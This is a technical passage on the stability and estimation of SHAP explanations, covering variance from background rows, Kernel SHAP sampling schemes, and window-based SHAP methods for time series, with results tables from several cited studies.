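Even if a run evaluates every coalition, its result can change with the background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this on four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows. They then recorded how often the two explanations disagreed across the ten possible pairs of runs.

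The table shows the results for an FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the architecture of language models to tables.

| Dataset | Features | Possible coalitions | Coalition budget | Pairs with different leading features | Pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 256 | 256 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 42.9% | 49% |

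On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the leading feature for the same borrower differed between two runs in 42.9 percent of comparisons. For about two-thirds of the 9,000 borrowers in the test, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs.

For the datasets with 8 or 10 features, the budget is large enough to cover every coalition, and the library's rule evaluates them all. The model is also fixed, so the disagreement on Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit must come from the background rows. Hwang and colleagues are more cautious about their results as a whole, because on German Credit the budget covers less than 2 percent of the coalitions, so the variation comes from both the choice of coalitions and the background rows.

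Their tests with larger backgrounds support this division. When they used all 313 training rows as the background for Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared. On German Credit, they used all 790 training rows, so the background could no longer vary, but the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the two neural networks. This suggests that the sampled coalitions caused the remaining disagreement.

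### A small distance and a different answer

The same explanations looked stable by another measure. Hwang and colleagues also compared the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions in each pair with the distance expected between randomly generated lists. With 100 background rows, almost no pair in any of the datasets was farther apart than that expected distance.

However, the threshold is very lenient for Give Me Some Credit. It comes from random lists whose entries add up to 0.4, and its lowest setting for ten features is about 0.125. In a related comparison, the average distance between an explanation using 100 random rows and one using the full training set was 0.006 to 0.010. Only 6.7 percent of borrowers in the data fell seriously behind on payments, so most predictions are probably close to the average and leave little to divide among the features. An error of 0.01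 is small compared with 0.125, but it can reverse the order of two features with attributions of 0.020 and 0.015.

Whether variation between runs matters depends on how people use the explanation. A single run may be enough for someone who needs only the approximate size of each attribution. But a bank that tells a customer the main reason for a refusal needs the attributions to be ranked correctly.

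For one applicant in German Credit, the order changed widely between runs, even though the model gave a 94 percent probability that the applicant was a bad risk. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case, since the typical applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. But a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, and on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

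When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49 to 19 percent. That takes 16 times as many model calls, and with 100 rows, explaining the 9,000 test cases once already took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

Choosing the 100 rows with Compress Then Explain (CTE), which selects rows that together resemble the full dataset, reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. Conditional filling did not remove the variation either. On Diabetes, the FT-Transformer's leading feature changed in 5.2 percent of pairs with conditional filling and 7.1 percent with marginal filling.

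K-means summaries of the background produced much more repeatable explanations, but these often differed from the explanation based on the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the k-means explanations had different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6 percent for random rows. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks produced slightly different predictions in the two sets of runs.

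These explanations compare each prediction with 100 cluster centres instead of the full data. An analyst who checked only repeatability would have preferred k-means and missed the difference.

Hwang and colleagues also compared these effects with those of retraining the model. On the two small datasets, retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones, rerunning SHAP had the greater effect. One plausible reason is that models trained on a few hundred rows differ more from one another.

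### How quickly the noise falls

The theory of the variation that comes from coalitions is well developed. Covert and Lee split Kernel SHAP's error into bias, which would remain after averaging over many runs, and variance, which differs from run to run. They explained one prediction of a census income model 250 times and found that almost all of the error was variance. They also built a provably unbiased version, but its variance was much higher. On four tabular datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many coalitions as ordinary Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy.

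The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. Halving the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the attributions, therefore takes four times as many coalitions. Covert and Lee proved the 1/n rate for their unbiased version of Kernel SHAP and observed it for the ordinary version. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved it for the ordinary version and gave a formula for the size of the error.

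This makes it possible to predict how long an explanation will take. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If that ratio is 5 percent for the weather station after 2,720 coalitions, reducing it to 1 percent takes 25 times as many, or 68,000. With 100 background rows and a millisecond per call, one explanation would then take almost two hours.

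However, this rule measures only the noise from sampled coalitions. If a run uses the same 100 background rows throughout, the estimated error does not include the effect of choosing other rows. On Give Me Some Credit, Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition, so this kind of error estimate would have been zero, even though the leading feature often changed.

Another method from the same work could cover both sources of randomness. To explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, Covert and Lee draw a new random case with each coalition, so the error estimate includes the randomness from both draws. One could similarly draw a new background row with each coalition when explaining a single prediction. The outputs for the empty and full coalitions would still have to be accurate, but that takes only one pass through the background data and one more model call.

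### Why it helps to sample in pairs

Covert and Lee also propose paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, the set of players not in that coalition. The table shows how many coalitions ordinary Kernel SHAP needed for each one the paired version needed.

| Dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Census income | 12.7 |
| Bank marketing | 7.4 |
| German credit | 13.7 |
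| Breast cancer genes | 2.5 |

The average is about nine. Most users already get these gains, because the SHAP library samples in pairs.

Mayer and Wüthrich explain part of the gain by proving that paired Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values if players interact only in pairs. In such a game, each player has its own effect, and two players may also have a joint effect, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

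Paired sampling measures the contribution of any coalition S in two ways. The output for S gives how much S adds to the empty coalition, and the output for its complement gives how much the full coalition loses when S is removed. Both measurements fully include a joint effect between two features in S, and neither includes a joint effect between two features outside S. A joint effect between a feature in S and one outside it is missing from the first measurement and fully included in the second. The average therefore includes half of it, which is exactly the share of the feature in S.

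The average therefore equals the sum of the Shapley values of the players in S. In the two-player game from the first section, A adds 4 to the empty coalition, and the full coalition loses 8 when A leaves. The average, 6, is A's Shapley value. With 336 cells, 335 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough to calculate every attribution exactly. Layer 1 contains such a set, so ST-SHAP's shortcut is also exact for these games. The shortcut's failures on Credit Card and Dry Bean must come from interactions among three or more features.

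*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends the result to all games. It proves that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a larger regression with a separate term for every pair of players. For the weather station, paired sampling avoids having to estimate 56,280 extra terms. If the background stays fixed, any remaining variation between paired runs comes from interactions among at least three players.

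PolySHAP can also include larger interactions, but it needs more coalitions than the regression has terms, and the station's 336 cells form about 6.3 million groups of three. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the method also works with a selected set of interactions, which may be more practical for a series. A user could include only groups of three successive hours from the same channel, which would add 308 terms for the station. This would help if the model mainly responds to short local patterns.

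Pairing also works for methods that add players in a random order, as TempShap does. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order, used forwards and then backwards, gives the exact values if interactions are only between pairs. If a model adds up separate scores for separate groups of inputs, such as one score per channel, a single order also gives the exact total for each group, however complicated the interactions within it. Kernel SHAP does not guarantee this.

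In a test with ten players, the random-order method had less variance per sample than paired Kernel SHAP, but each sample required about 20 evaluations instead of two. For the same number of evaluations, paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate.

### Drawing every coalition size equally often

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how often Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of each size. A leverage score measures how much one data point can influence a regression. In Kernel SHAP's regression, a coalition of s of the M players has a score of 1/C(M, s), so the scores of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1. Sampling by leverage score therefore means choosing a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. The regression weights are adjusted so that the target is still the Shapley values.

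Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions much more often than leverage sampling does. For the weather station, about 427 of its 2,720 coalitions would come from layer 1, compared with about 16 under leverage sampling. Leverage sampling would spend most of the budget on coalitions of intermediate size, which are needed to explain the alarm based on ten high readings.

Musco and Witter prove that, with M players, the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M log M, which is little faster than M itself. The guarantee covers how well the regression fits the coalition values. The error in the attributions also depends on how well a sum of separate effects can describe the model, so strong interactions still require more samples.

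Leverage SHAP was tested on eight tabular datasets with tree models, for which the exact attributions could be calculated. The table shows the average squared error relative to the squared size of the true attributions, with ten coalitions per feature. The basic version of Kernel SHAP samples coalitions without pairing them.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
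| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

On average, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library, but it was only 29 percent lower on NHANES and 40 percent lower on Communities. The remaining error is not negligible, since a relative squared error of 0.0139 means the attributions are off by about 12 percent of their overall size.

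Musco and Witter also removed individual parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. Avoiding repeated coalitions helped when there were few features but had little effect when there were many, because repeats are then rare. A time series usually has many features, so pairing should matter more than avoiding repeats.

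### What should carry over to time series

None of these experiments used time series. Kelodjou and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, Covert and Lee, and Musco and Witter used tabular data, and Mayer and Wüthrich used small artificial games.

The mathematical results about sample size and pairing apply unchanged to time series, because they take the coalition values as given, whether or not the filled-in inputs are realistic. Better sampling would therefore only make the misleading marginal attributions of the two-reading alarm more consistent between runs.

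How much pairing helps with a time series depends on the model. The autoregressive forecasters from the second section have no interactions, so Kernel SHAP explains them exactly once it has enough independent coalitions. A neural network that recognises a shape across 20 steps may have strong interactions among many of them, and pairing cannot remove the noise from those interactions. Musco and Witter's tree models could combine at most four features along any one branch, so the errors for these models may be lower than for such a network. Covert and Lee's smallest gain from pairing was on the gene data, which had 100 columns, the most of their four tables, but they also used a different kind of model there.

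The sensitivity to background rows should also carry over, since each coalition value is still an average over a sample of past cases. Using a single fixed reference avoids this source of variation but narrows the question. For example, TimeSHAP uses one average event, so the variation measured between its runs comes only from the coalitions.

The closest evidence on size comes from another test by Hwang and colleagues, who explained models trained on Arrhythmia, a table with 278 features, mostly measurements from heart recordings. They used 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, and limited each explanation to ten features. Pairs of runs disagreed about the top feature 34 to 38 percent of the time and about the top three 78 to 84 percent of the time. On average, two runs shared only about five of their ten features. In most disagreements about the top three, one run gave exactly zero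 to a feature that the other ranked in its top three. The SHAP library's default of keeping ten features would create the same risk for a series with 336 cells.

However, ranking individual cells could make the explanations of a series look less stable than they are. If the top-ranked cell moves from the temperature at 2 p.m. to the temperature at 3 p.m., a forecaster would draw almost the same conclusion from both explanations, but the ranking counts this as just as large a change as a move to last night's air pressure. A fairer comparison would count a shift of one hour as a small disagreement, for example by adding up the attributions of neighbouring hours before comparing the runs.

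## Explaining windows instead of single time points

An analyst can also group neighbouring time steps into windows before calculating SHAP values, and treat each window as a single player. Suppose a hospital records one variable every hour for five days, or 120 hours. With one player per hour, the number of possible coalitions has 37 digits. With ten-hour windows, there are only 12 players and 4,096 coalitions. When a coalition leaves out a window, SHAP replaces all ten of its readings together.

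Windows also make the filled-in series more realistic. If each player is present half the time, a coalition of single hours switches between real and substitute values about 60 times in 120 hours. A coalition of windows switches five or six times. Fewer switches would help with the alarm that goes off when two successive readings differ by more than 1.5. Of the 119 pairs of successive readings, 108 lie inside a window, so both readings are real or both come from the same background series. Filling can cause false alarms only at the 11 boundaries between windows.

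Merging players into a window can also change their total credit. A window's attribution equals the sum of its hours' separate attributions if players interact only in pairs, but it may differ if three or more interact together. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular hours all keep their real values, and 0 otherwise. As separate players, the hours get 1/3 each, so the first two get 2/3 in total. If those two form a window, the window and the third hour get 1/2 each. Both results are correct, but each grouping defines a different game, so attributions from different groupings are not directly comparable.

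### Three ways to place the windows

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) presents three algorithms for explaining classifiers using windows instead of single time points. Each variable has its own windows, and Kernel SHAP estimates each window's attribution.

- Stationary WindowSHAP cuts the series into windows of equal length, except that the last one may be shorter.
- Sliding WindowSHAP gives each variable two players, the steps inside a window and the steps outside it. It calculates their attributions, keeps the one for the inside, moves the window along and repeats. A step's attribution is an average over the windows that cover it.
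- Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as one window. It cuts a window in half if its attribution exceeds a threshold, and repeats this until no window exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

Fixed windows may explain the steps near a boundary poorly, which the sliding version addresses. The dynamic version gives more detail where the attributions are large. It can merge unimportant steps anywhere in the series, while TimeSHAP's pruning merges them only at the start.

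However, Dynamic WindowSHAP can miss effects that cancel, as that pruning can. If the two halves of a series contribute +0.3 and −0.3, their sum is zero, so the algorithm never divides the series. The published rule also compares the threshold with the signed attribution, not its absolute value, so a window with a large negative attribution would stay whole.

Nayebi and colleagues see an advantage in some of this cancellation. Kernel SHAP may give neighbouring steps large attributions with opposite signs, and the window's small total then shows that the window as a whole matters little. That is reasonable if the opposite signs are noise, but if a model responds to a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall, the user would want to see both.

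The threshold is also hard to set, because the total to divide varies between patients. Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that one threshold will not suit every case, even for the same model. They also note that all variables share one window length, although a laboratory result may change much more slowly than a heart rate.

### Tests on clinical data

Nayebi and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on each of three datasets.

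| Data | Number of series | Length | Variables | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records after brain injury | 900 | 120 hours | 62 | Good or poor recovery after six months |
| Bedside monitoring after brain injury | 5,816 | 360 steps of 10 seconds | 8 | Prolonged high pressure inside the skull |
| MIMIC-III intensive-care records | 22,988 | 48 hours | 26 | Death within the next 48 hours |

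The hospital records have the most cells per series, at 7,440. Kernel SHAP needed 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory to explain one series. Merging each variable's cells into ten-hour windows reduced the number of players from 7,440 to 744 and cut the processor time by 80 percent.

The saving is modest compared with the fall in possible coalitions because Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of them. With the SHAP library's default settings, the sample would shrink by 79 percent, from 16,928 coalitions to 3,536, which would account for almost the entire saving. The smaller sample would still provide more information per player, with about 4.8 coalitions per window compared with 2.3 per cell.

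To compare the explanations, Nayebi and colleagues ran two deletion tests on 50 test cases from each dataset. In one, they replaced each important value with the series' maximum minus that value. In the other, they replaced whole intervals that began at important points with the series' average. They rated an explanation as better if these replacements caused a larger rise in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error.

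WindowSHAP did best in most of the comparisons. On the bedside data, perturbing the points it ranked highest raised the loss more than twice as much as perturbing those ranked highest by Kernel SHAP or TimeSHAP. On the hospital records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP were about equal, and both did better than Kernel SHAP. On MIMIC-III, however, Kernel SHAP scored highest on the interval test by a negligible margin.

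These results are weaker evidence than they seem. If the data are in raw units, the first test would turn a heart rate of 80 into 20 for a patient whose maximum was 100, so the loss may rise because the input is unrealistic. Windows also give neighbouring steps the same attribution, so the test tends to replace long blocks instead of scattered points. A recurrent network may react more strongly to a block even if the scattered points matter just as much. Nayebi and colleagues also chose settings with a grid search, which tries many combinations. This could have helped WindowSHAP, which had up to two settings to tune, but not Kernel SHAP, which had none.

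For one MIMIC-III patient, Kernel SHAP spread large attributions over almost all the variables and hours, while Dynamic WindowSHAP concentrated them in the final hours. Dynamic WindowSHAP used just two windows for heart rate. Heart rate in the first half of the record counted towards survival, and in the second half, when it was higher, it counted towards death. This explanation is easier to read and medically plausible, but it may still misrepresent the network.

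### A two-player game at every position

TSHAP, the method that Le Nguyen and Ifrim used in their experiment on backgrounds, reduces each calculation to two players. One is a window and the other is the rest of the series. The window's attribution is

φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x without w) ] + ½ [ f(w alone) − f ].

Here f(x) is the output for the real series. "x without w" fills the window from the background, and "w alone" fills everything else. TimeSHAP uses the same formula to decide which old events to prune, but TSHAP uses it for the explanation itself:

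1. Place a window at the start of the series and calculate φ(w) for each background series. Average the results.
2. Move the window a few steps along and repeat until it reaches the end.
3. Estimate the attributions of the skipped positions by interpolating between their neighbours.
4. Divide each window's attribution by its length. Give each time step the average of these figures over all the windows that contain it.

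The model's outputs for the real series and the background are the same at every window position, so each new position needs only two model calls per background series. In Le Nguyen and Ifrim's synthetic test, the series had 200 steps, and the window covered 20 steps and moved five at a time. This gives 37 positions, which require 2,251 model calls per explanation with 30 background series.

Averaging over overlapping windows spreads credit to steps that don't matter. If a 20-step window overlaps an important stretch by a single step, it can receive an attribution, which the averaging then spreads to the other 19 steps. A variant called TSHAP ROI (for "regions of interest") reduces this. It keeps the windows whose attributions are at least about a tenth of the largest in absolute size, and joins consecutive ones into a region. It then calculates a new two-player attribution for each region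 and sets all other steps to zero.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared these methods on the program that counts cycles in two stretches of sine wave, using all the training series as the background. Precision is the share of steps marked as relevant that were relevant and were given the correct sign. Recall is the share of relevant steps that the method found.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | Run time (seconds) |
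|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 533.99 |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.91 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 |

TSHAP and Sliding WindowSHAP have almost the same scores because they use the same two-player game for a series with one channel. Sliding WindowSHAP uses Kernel SHAP, which can evaluate all four coalitions of two players, so it is as exact as TSHAP. The methods differ only in details such as the interpolation. They would differ more with several channels, because Sliding WindowSHAP gives each channel its own pair of players. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested TSHAP only on single-channel series.

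TSHAP was 90 times as fast as Stationary WindowSHAP, but much of the gap may come from how WindowSHAP's software samples coalitions and runs the model, rather than from the fixed windows themselves. Shapley Value Sampling, which adds players in random orders, also used ten equal segments and reached almost exactly the same scores as Stationary WindowSHAP in under eight seconds.

Feature Ablation is even simpler because it replaces one segment at a time and records the change in output, without averaging over coalitions. It scored slightly higher than the two methods that estimate Shapley values for ten fixed segments, and took a fraction of the time. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer Shapley values to Feature Ablation. It mainly shows an advantage for overlapping windows, which are less likely to cut a sine wave at an awkward place.

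Dynamic WindowSHAP did much better when the program returned the total frequency instead of a class, with similarities of 0.867 and 0.874 for the two reference values. This may be because the outputs were then much larger, so more windows exceeded the same threshold and the algorithm divided the series more finely.

### What "exact" covers

Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe TSHAP's attributions as exact SHAP values. They are exact for each two-player game, but TSHAP uses a separate game for each window. The attributions from these separate games may differ from those of a single game in which all the windows are players.

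Suppose a series is divided into three windows, and the model outputs 0 for the background. The table shows each window's attribution under three simple rules.

| The output is 1 if | Effect of removing one segment from the real series | Effect of adding one segment to the background | Attribution in its own two-player game | Sum over three segments | Attribution in the three-player game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
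| All three segments are present | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| At least one is present | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| At least two are present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

In every row, the output rises from 0 for the background to 1 for the real series, so by efficiency the attributions in the three-player game add up to 1. The attributions that TSHAP reports from the separate games add up to 1.5 or 0. Each separate game satisfies efficiency only when the attribution of "everything else" is included, and TSHAP does not report it.

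Like ST-SHAP's shortcut in the previous section, TSHAP's formula leaves out every coalition between the smallest and the largest. ST-SHAP at least corrects the total, which would give 1/3 in all three rows, but TSHAP does not.

For windows that don't overlap, the two-player games give the same values as the full game if the windows interact only in pairs. But they can fail badly for the alarm that needs at least ten high readings out of 24. If 20 of today's readings are high, removing any three-hour window leaves at least 17, and adding one to a low background gives at most three. Neither change switches the alarm, so every window gets zero, even though the alarm is on today and off for the background.

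Overlapping windows can make the attributions add up to the wrong total even without interactions. If a forecaster returns its newest reading, which is 1 today and 0 in the background, the attributions should add up to 1. With ten-step windows that move one step at a time, only the last window contains the newest reading, so that window gets 1 and the others get 0.

Dividing by the window's length gives the newest step 0.1. The step before it belongs to two windows, one with an attribution of 1 and one with 0, so it gets 0.05. The next gets 0.033, and the values keep falling to 0.01 for the tenth. They add up to only 0.29. The largest attribution is still in the right place, but a user could not read any of these values as a share of the forecast. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's synthetic test could not detect this kind of error, because multiplying every attribution by the same constant does not change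 cosine similarity.

Huang and colleagues reduce the work differently. Because they assume that the model's evidence depends on how segments are connected in time, ShapeX considers only the coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected to the one it is explaining. With this restriction, the work per segment grows in proportion to the number of segments. ShapeX includes more combinations than TSHAP's two-player game, but the result still depends on which segments count as connected.

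### Five datasets and five winners

Le Nguyen and Ifrim also explained MiniROCKET, a fast variant of ROCKET, on five real two-class datasets. In their deletion test, they replaced the most important 10 percent of the data with zeros, separately for positive and negative attributions. Removing positive evidence should lower the model's probability, and removing negative evidence should raise it. The score is the difference between the two resulting probabilities.

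| Dataset | TSHAP | TSHAP ROI | Stationary WindowSHAP | Sliding WindowSHAP | Dynamic WindowSHAP | LIMESegment | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.424 | 0.241 | 0.034 | 0.412 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.000 |
| Wine | 0.059 | 0.338 | 0.206 | 0.068 | 0.355 | 0.197 | 0.154 |
| BirdChicken | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.106 | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| ECG200 | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.123 | −0.003 |
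| Chinatown | 0.230 | 0.008 | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.288 | −0.013 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.027 |

TSHAP has the highest average, but a different method does best on each dataset. One of these methods is LIMESegment, which does not use Shapley values. It splits a series where the patterns change and fits a simple linear model to the effects of altering the segments.

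On the Wine dataset, random attributions scored 0.154, more than twice as high as TSHAP. They should score about zero, because chance alone decides which points count as positive and which as negative. Their score therefore suggests enough noise to make many of the differences on that dataset meaningless. The average still gives Wine the same weight as each of the other four datasets.

The time savings are clearer. The two versions of TSHAP took seven minutes in total to explain all five datasets, and Sliding WindowSHAP took slightly longer. Stationary WindowSHAP took more than five hours.

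Kim and Park later tested WindowSHAP and TSHAP on data with several channels, using one type of recurrent network. Their four datasets covered phone motion sensors, an electricity transformer, heart recordings and share prices. In a deletion test, TSHAP scored 41 to 100 percent higher than WindowSHAP on three datasets and tied with it on the heart recordings. TimeSHAP beat WindowSHAP on three of the four datasets, contrary to what Nayebi and colleagues found.

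Kernel SHAP with one player per cell came last on all four. But every method had the same budget of model queries, and each heart recording contains 12,000 cells. A regression cannot reliably estimate so many attributions from a small sample, so windows may have done better partly because their estimates were less noisy.

In Kim and Park's timings on the transformer data, TSHAP took 0.465 seconds with 50 queries and WindowSHAP took 0.534, both far longer than Kernel SHAP. Using windows does not make each query faster, so it saves time only if having fewer players makes it possible to use fewer queries.

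### Choosing the length

A window that is too long can combine unrelated events, while one that is too short brings back the problems of single time points. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) measured how much window length matters for TSHAP. The table uses the same kind of deletion score as Le Nguyen and Ifrim and gives window lengths as a share of the series.

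| Dataset | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.225 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Chinatown | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 | −0.018 |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.423 |

As the window gets longer, the score rises steadily on Strawberry but falls steadily on GunPointMaleVersusFemale, a dataset of recorded hand movements, so no single percentage suits both. Chinatown has only 24 steps, so its first three columns all use a window of two steps.

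Skandali also varied the number of boundaries in LIMESegment. In examples from the Strawberry and GunPointMaleVersusFemale datasets, the segments rated most important under different numbers of boundaries did not overlap, even though the model and series were the same.

The scores for LIMESegment are harder to interpret. On Chinatown, they fell from 0.371 with seven boundaries to 0.004 with 15. Skandali's test reverses the order of the values in the most important segment and measures the change in the prediction. With 15 boundaries in 24 steps, the average segment has only 1.5 steps, and reversing a one-step segment changes nothing. The low score may therefore be due more to the test than to the quality of the explanation.

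Skandali's own method uses an algorithm called PELT to choose the number of segments. PELT minimizes the variation within segments plus a fixed penalty for every boundary, so it adds a boundary only if that reduces the variation by more than the penalty. The method then computes a two-player attribution for each segment, as in TSHAP. The user no longer sets the number of segments directly, but the size of the penalty still affects it.

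### Where to put the boundaries

Many algorithms try to split a series where its behaviour changes, and the resulting segments might make better players than equal windows. Papadeas and colleagues tested this by comparing eight segmentation methods, including equal-length windows, on four classifiers: MiniRocket, the neural network ResNet, and two methods that combine decision trees. The series in the five datasets ranged in length from 150 steps for hand movements to 4,767 for recordings of starlight.

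They estimated the attributions with Shapley Value Sampling, using either zeros or the average training series as the background. Two measures of quality then replaced points in order of their attributions:

- InterpretTime replaces points with random or average values and tracks the fall in the model's probability. It uses only points with positive attributions.
- AUC Difference replaces points with values from the average series of an opposing class. It then starts with that average series and restores the real points in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly in the first case and rise quickly in the second.

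For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation method nor the background made much difference. Splitting the series into equal lengths usually worked as well as the other methods or better, and it needed no extra computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method that places them. Their published figures compare segmentation methods, backgrounds and types of replacement, but none varies the number of segments alone. Skandali's results for TSHAP support this conclusion more directly.

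Papadeas and colleagues found that, on most of these datasets, the specialised algorithms produced segments very similar to equal-length ones. This explains why equal lengths did well, but it also means the results do not show that badly placed boundaries are harmless.

The recordings of starlight were an exception. For these, the best segmentation depended on how the researchers evaluated it. Three of the algorithms divided the recordings into a mix of very long and very short segments. With ResNet as the classifier and zeros as the background, these three did worse than the others when InterpretTime replaced points with random values. They did better when it replaced points with the overall average, especially with the average background. Most of the methods scored about the same on AUC Difference.

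MiniRocket produced two more exceptions, both involving the background. On the hand movements, the average series scored better on AUC Difference, while zeros scored better on InterpretTime. Papadeas and colleagues examined one of the segmentations to find out why. With the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly as InterpretTime replaced more points, then rose again. Removing more information should not help a classifier, so the InterpretTime result is doubtful here.

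On recordings of people lifting weights, the average series again scored best under AUC Difference, while the best choice under InterpretTime depended on the replacement values. InterpretTime's original procedure adds noise to the training data so that damaged series are more familiar to the model. Papadeas and colleagues left this step out because it made the classifiers that were not neural networks less accurate. They suggest that InterpretTime may be reliable only for neural networks.

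They prefer the average series to zeros because it did better in most of the few cases where the two differed substantially. In preliminary tests, a background of several randomly chosen training series gave slightly better results than either, but required much more computation.

Kim and Park found a less uniform pattern on the electricity-transformer data. They compared window boundaries placed where the data's distribution changed against the same number of evenly spaced boundaries. In their deletion test, the change points scored 25.9 and the even spacing 23.3 when related variables were grouped, but 18.2 and 20.8 when every variable was separate. Windows of equal length are a sensible default, but whether a more elaborate method would help can depend on how the rest of the Shapley game is set up, such as whether variables are grouped.

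### Dividing the credit within a window

Most quality tests rank individual time steps, so a segment's attribution has to become a number for each step. One option is to give every step the segment's whole attribution. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing it by the segment's length instead:

attribution of a step = attribution of its segment / number of steps in the segment.

Suppose a segment of 100 steps has an attribution of 0.3 and a segment of 10 steps has 0.2. If each step gets its segment's full attribution, every step in the long segment ranks above every step in the short one. Dividing each segment's attribution by its length gives the steps 0.003 and 0.02 instead, so those in the short segment rank higher. The divided values also add up to the seg
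attributions, 0.5 in total, whereas the undivided values would add up to 32.

In the tests by Papadeas and colleagues, this division improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest for methods that produced segments of uneven length. When the segments were equally long, almost nothing changed, because dividing every attribution by the same number doesn't change their ranking. Nayebi and colleagues had already included the division in WindowSHAP, although Papadeas and colleagues present it as new. TSHAP also divides by length.

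Part of the improvement comes from how the tests are designed. A deletion test measures how much the output changes for a given number of replaced steps, so it favors ranking segments by attribution per step. The undivided attributions, 0.3 and 0.2, still show which segment contributed most.

Dividing a window's credit evenly among its time steps is also only a convention. The model's outputs for whole windows don't show which step inside a window mattered, so a single spike and a steady rise can produce the same flat block of attributions. Zhao and colleagues planted two signals in a forecasting task and found that SHAP could not recover their timing when each player was a block of time steps.

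## A forecasting test with known answers

For their test with two planted signals, Zhao and colleagues generated series with eight channels, numbered 0 to 7, and 24 past steps, numbered 0 (oldest) to 23 (newest). The value to forecast is the average of channel 0 over steps 8 to 10 plus the average of channel 4 over steps 16 to 18, with some noise. A correct explanation should centre channel 0's importance on step 9 and channel 4's on step 17, and rank both channels above the other six.

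The channels form two correlated groups, so other channels contain some information about the two that affect the target. But values at different time steps are independent, so only the planted steps carry information about the target, and a network that forecasts well has to use them. The test used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on 12,000 series.

### Explaining the error of a forecast

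TempShap treats each of the 192 cells as a player and replaces absent cells with their channel's average in the training data. Its value function is

v(S) = −( y − ŷ(S) )²,

where y is the value that later occurred and ŷ(S) is the forecast when only the cells in S keep their real values. A higher payoff means a smaller error.

Suppose a model forecasts 15 degrees with every cell absent, and restoring one cell raises the forecast to 17. If the actual temperature is 18, the squared error falls from 9 to 1, so the cell contributes 8. If it is 13, the squared error rises from 4 to 16, so the same cell contributes −12. TempShap therefore explains a forecast's error, and it can't compute attributions until the actual temperature, y, is known.

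TempShap estimates the attributions with the paired random orders described earlier. Each pass covers every cell, so the cells don't require separate samples of coalitions. Three pairs of passes take 6 × 193 = 1,158 model calls per series.

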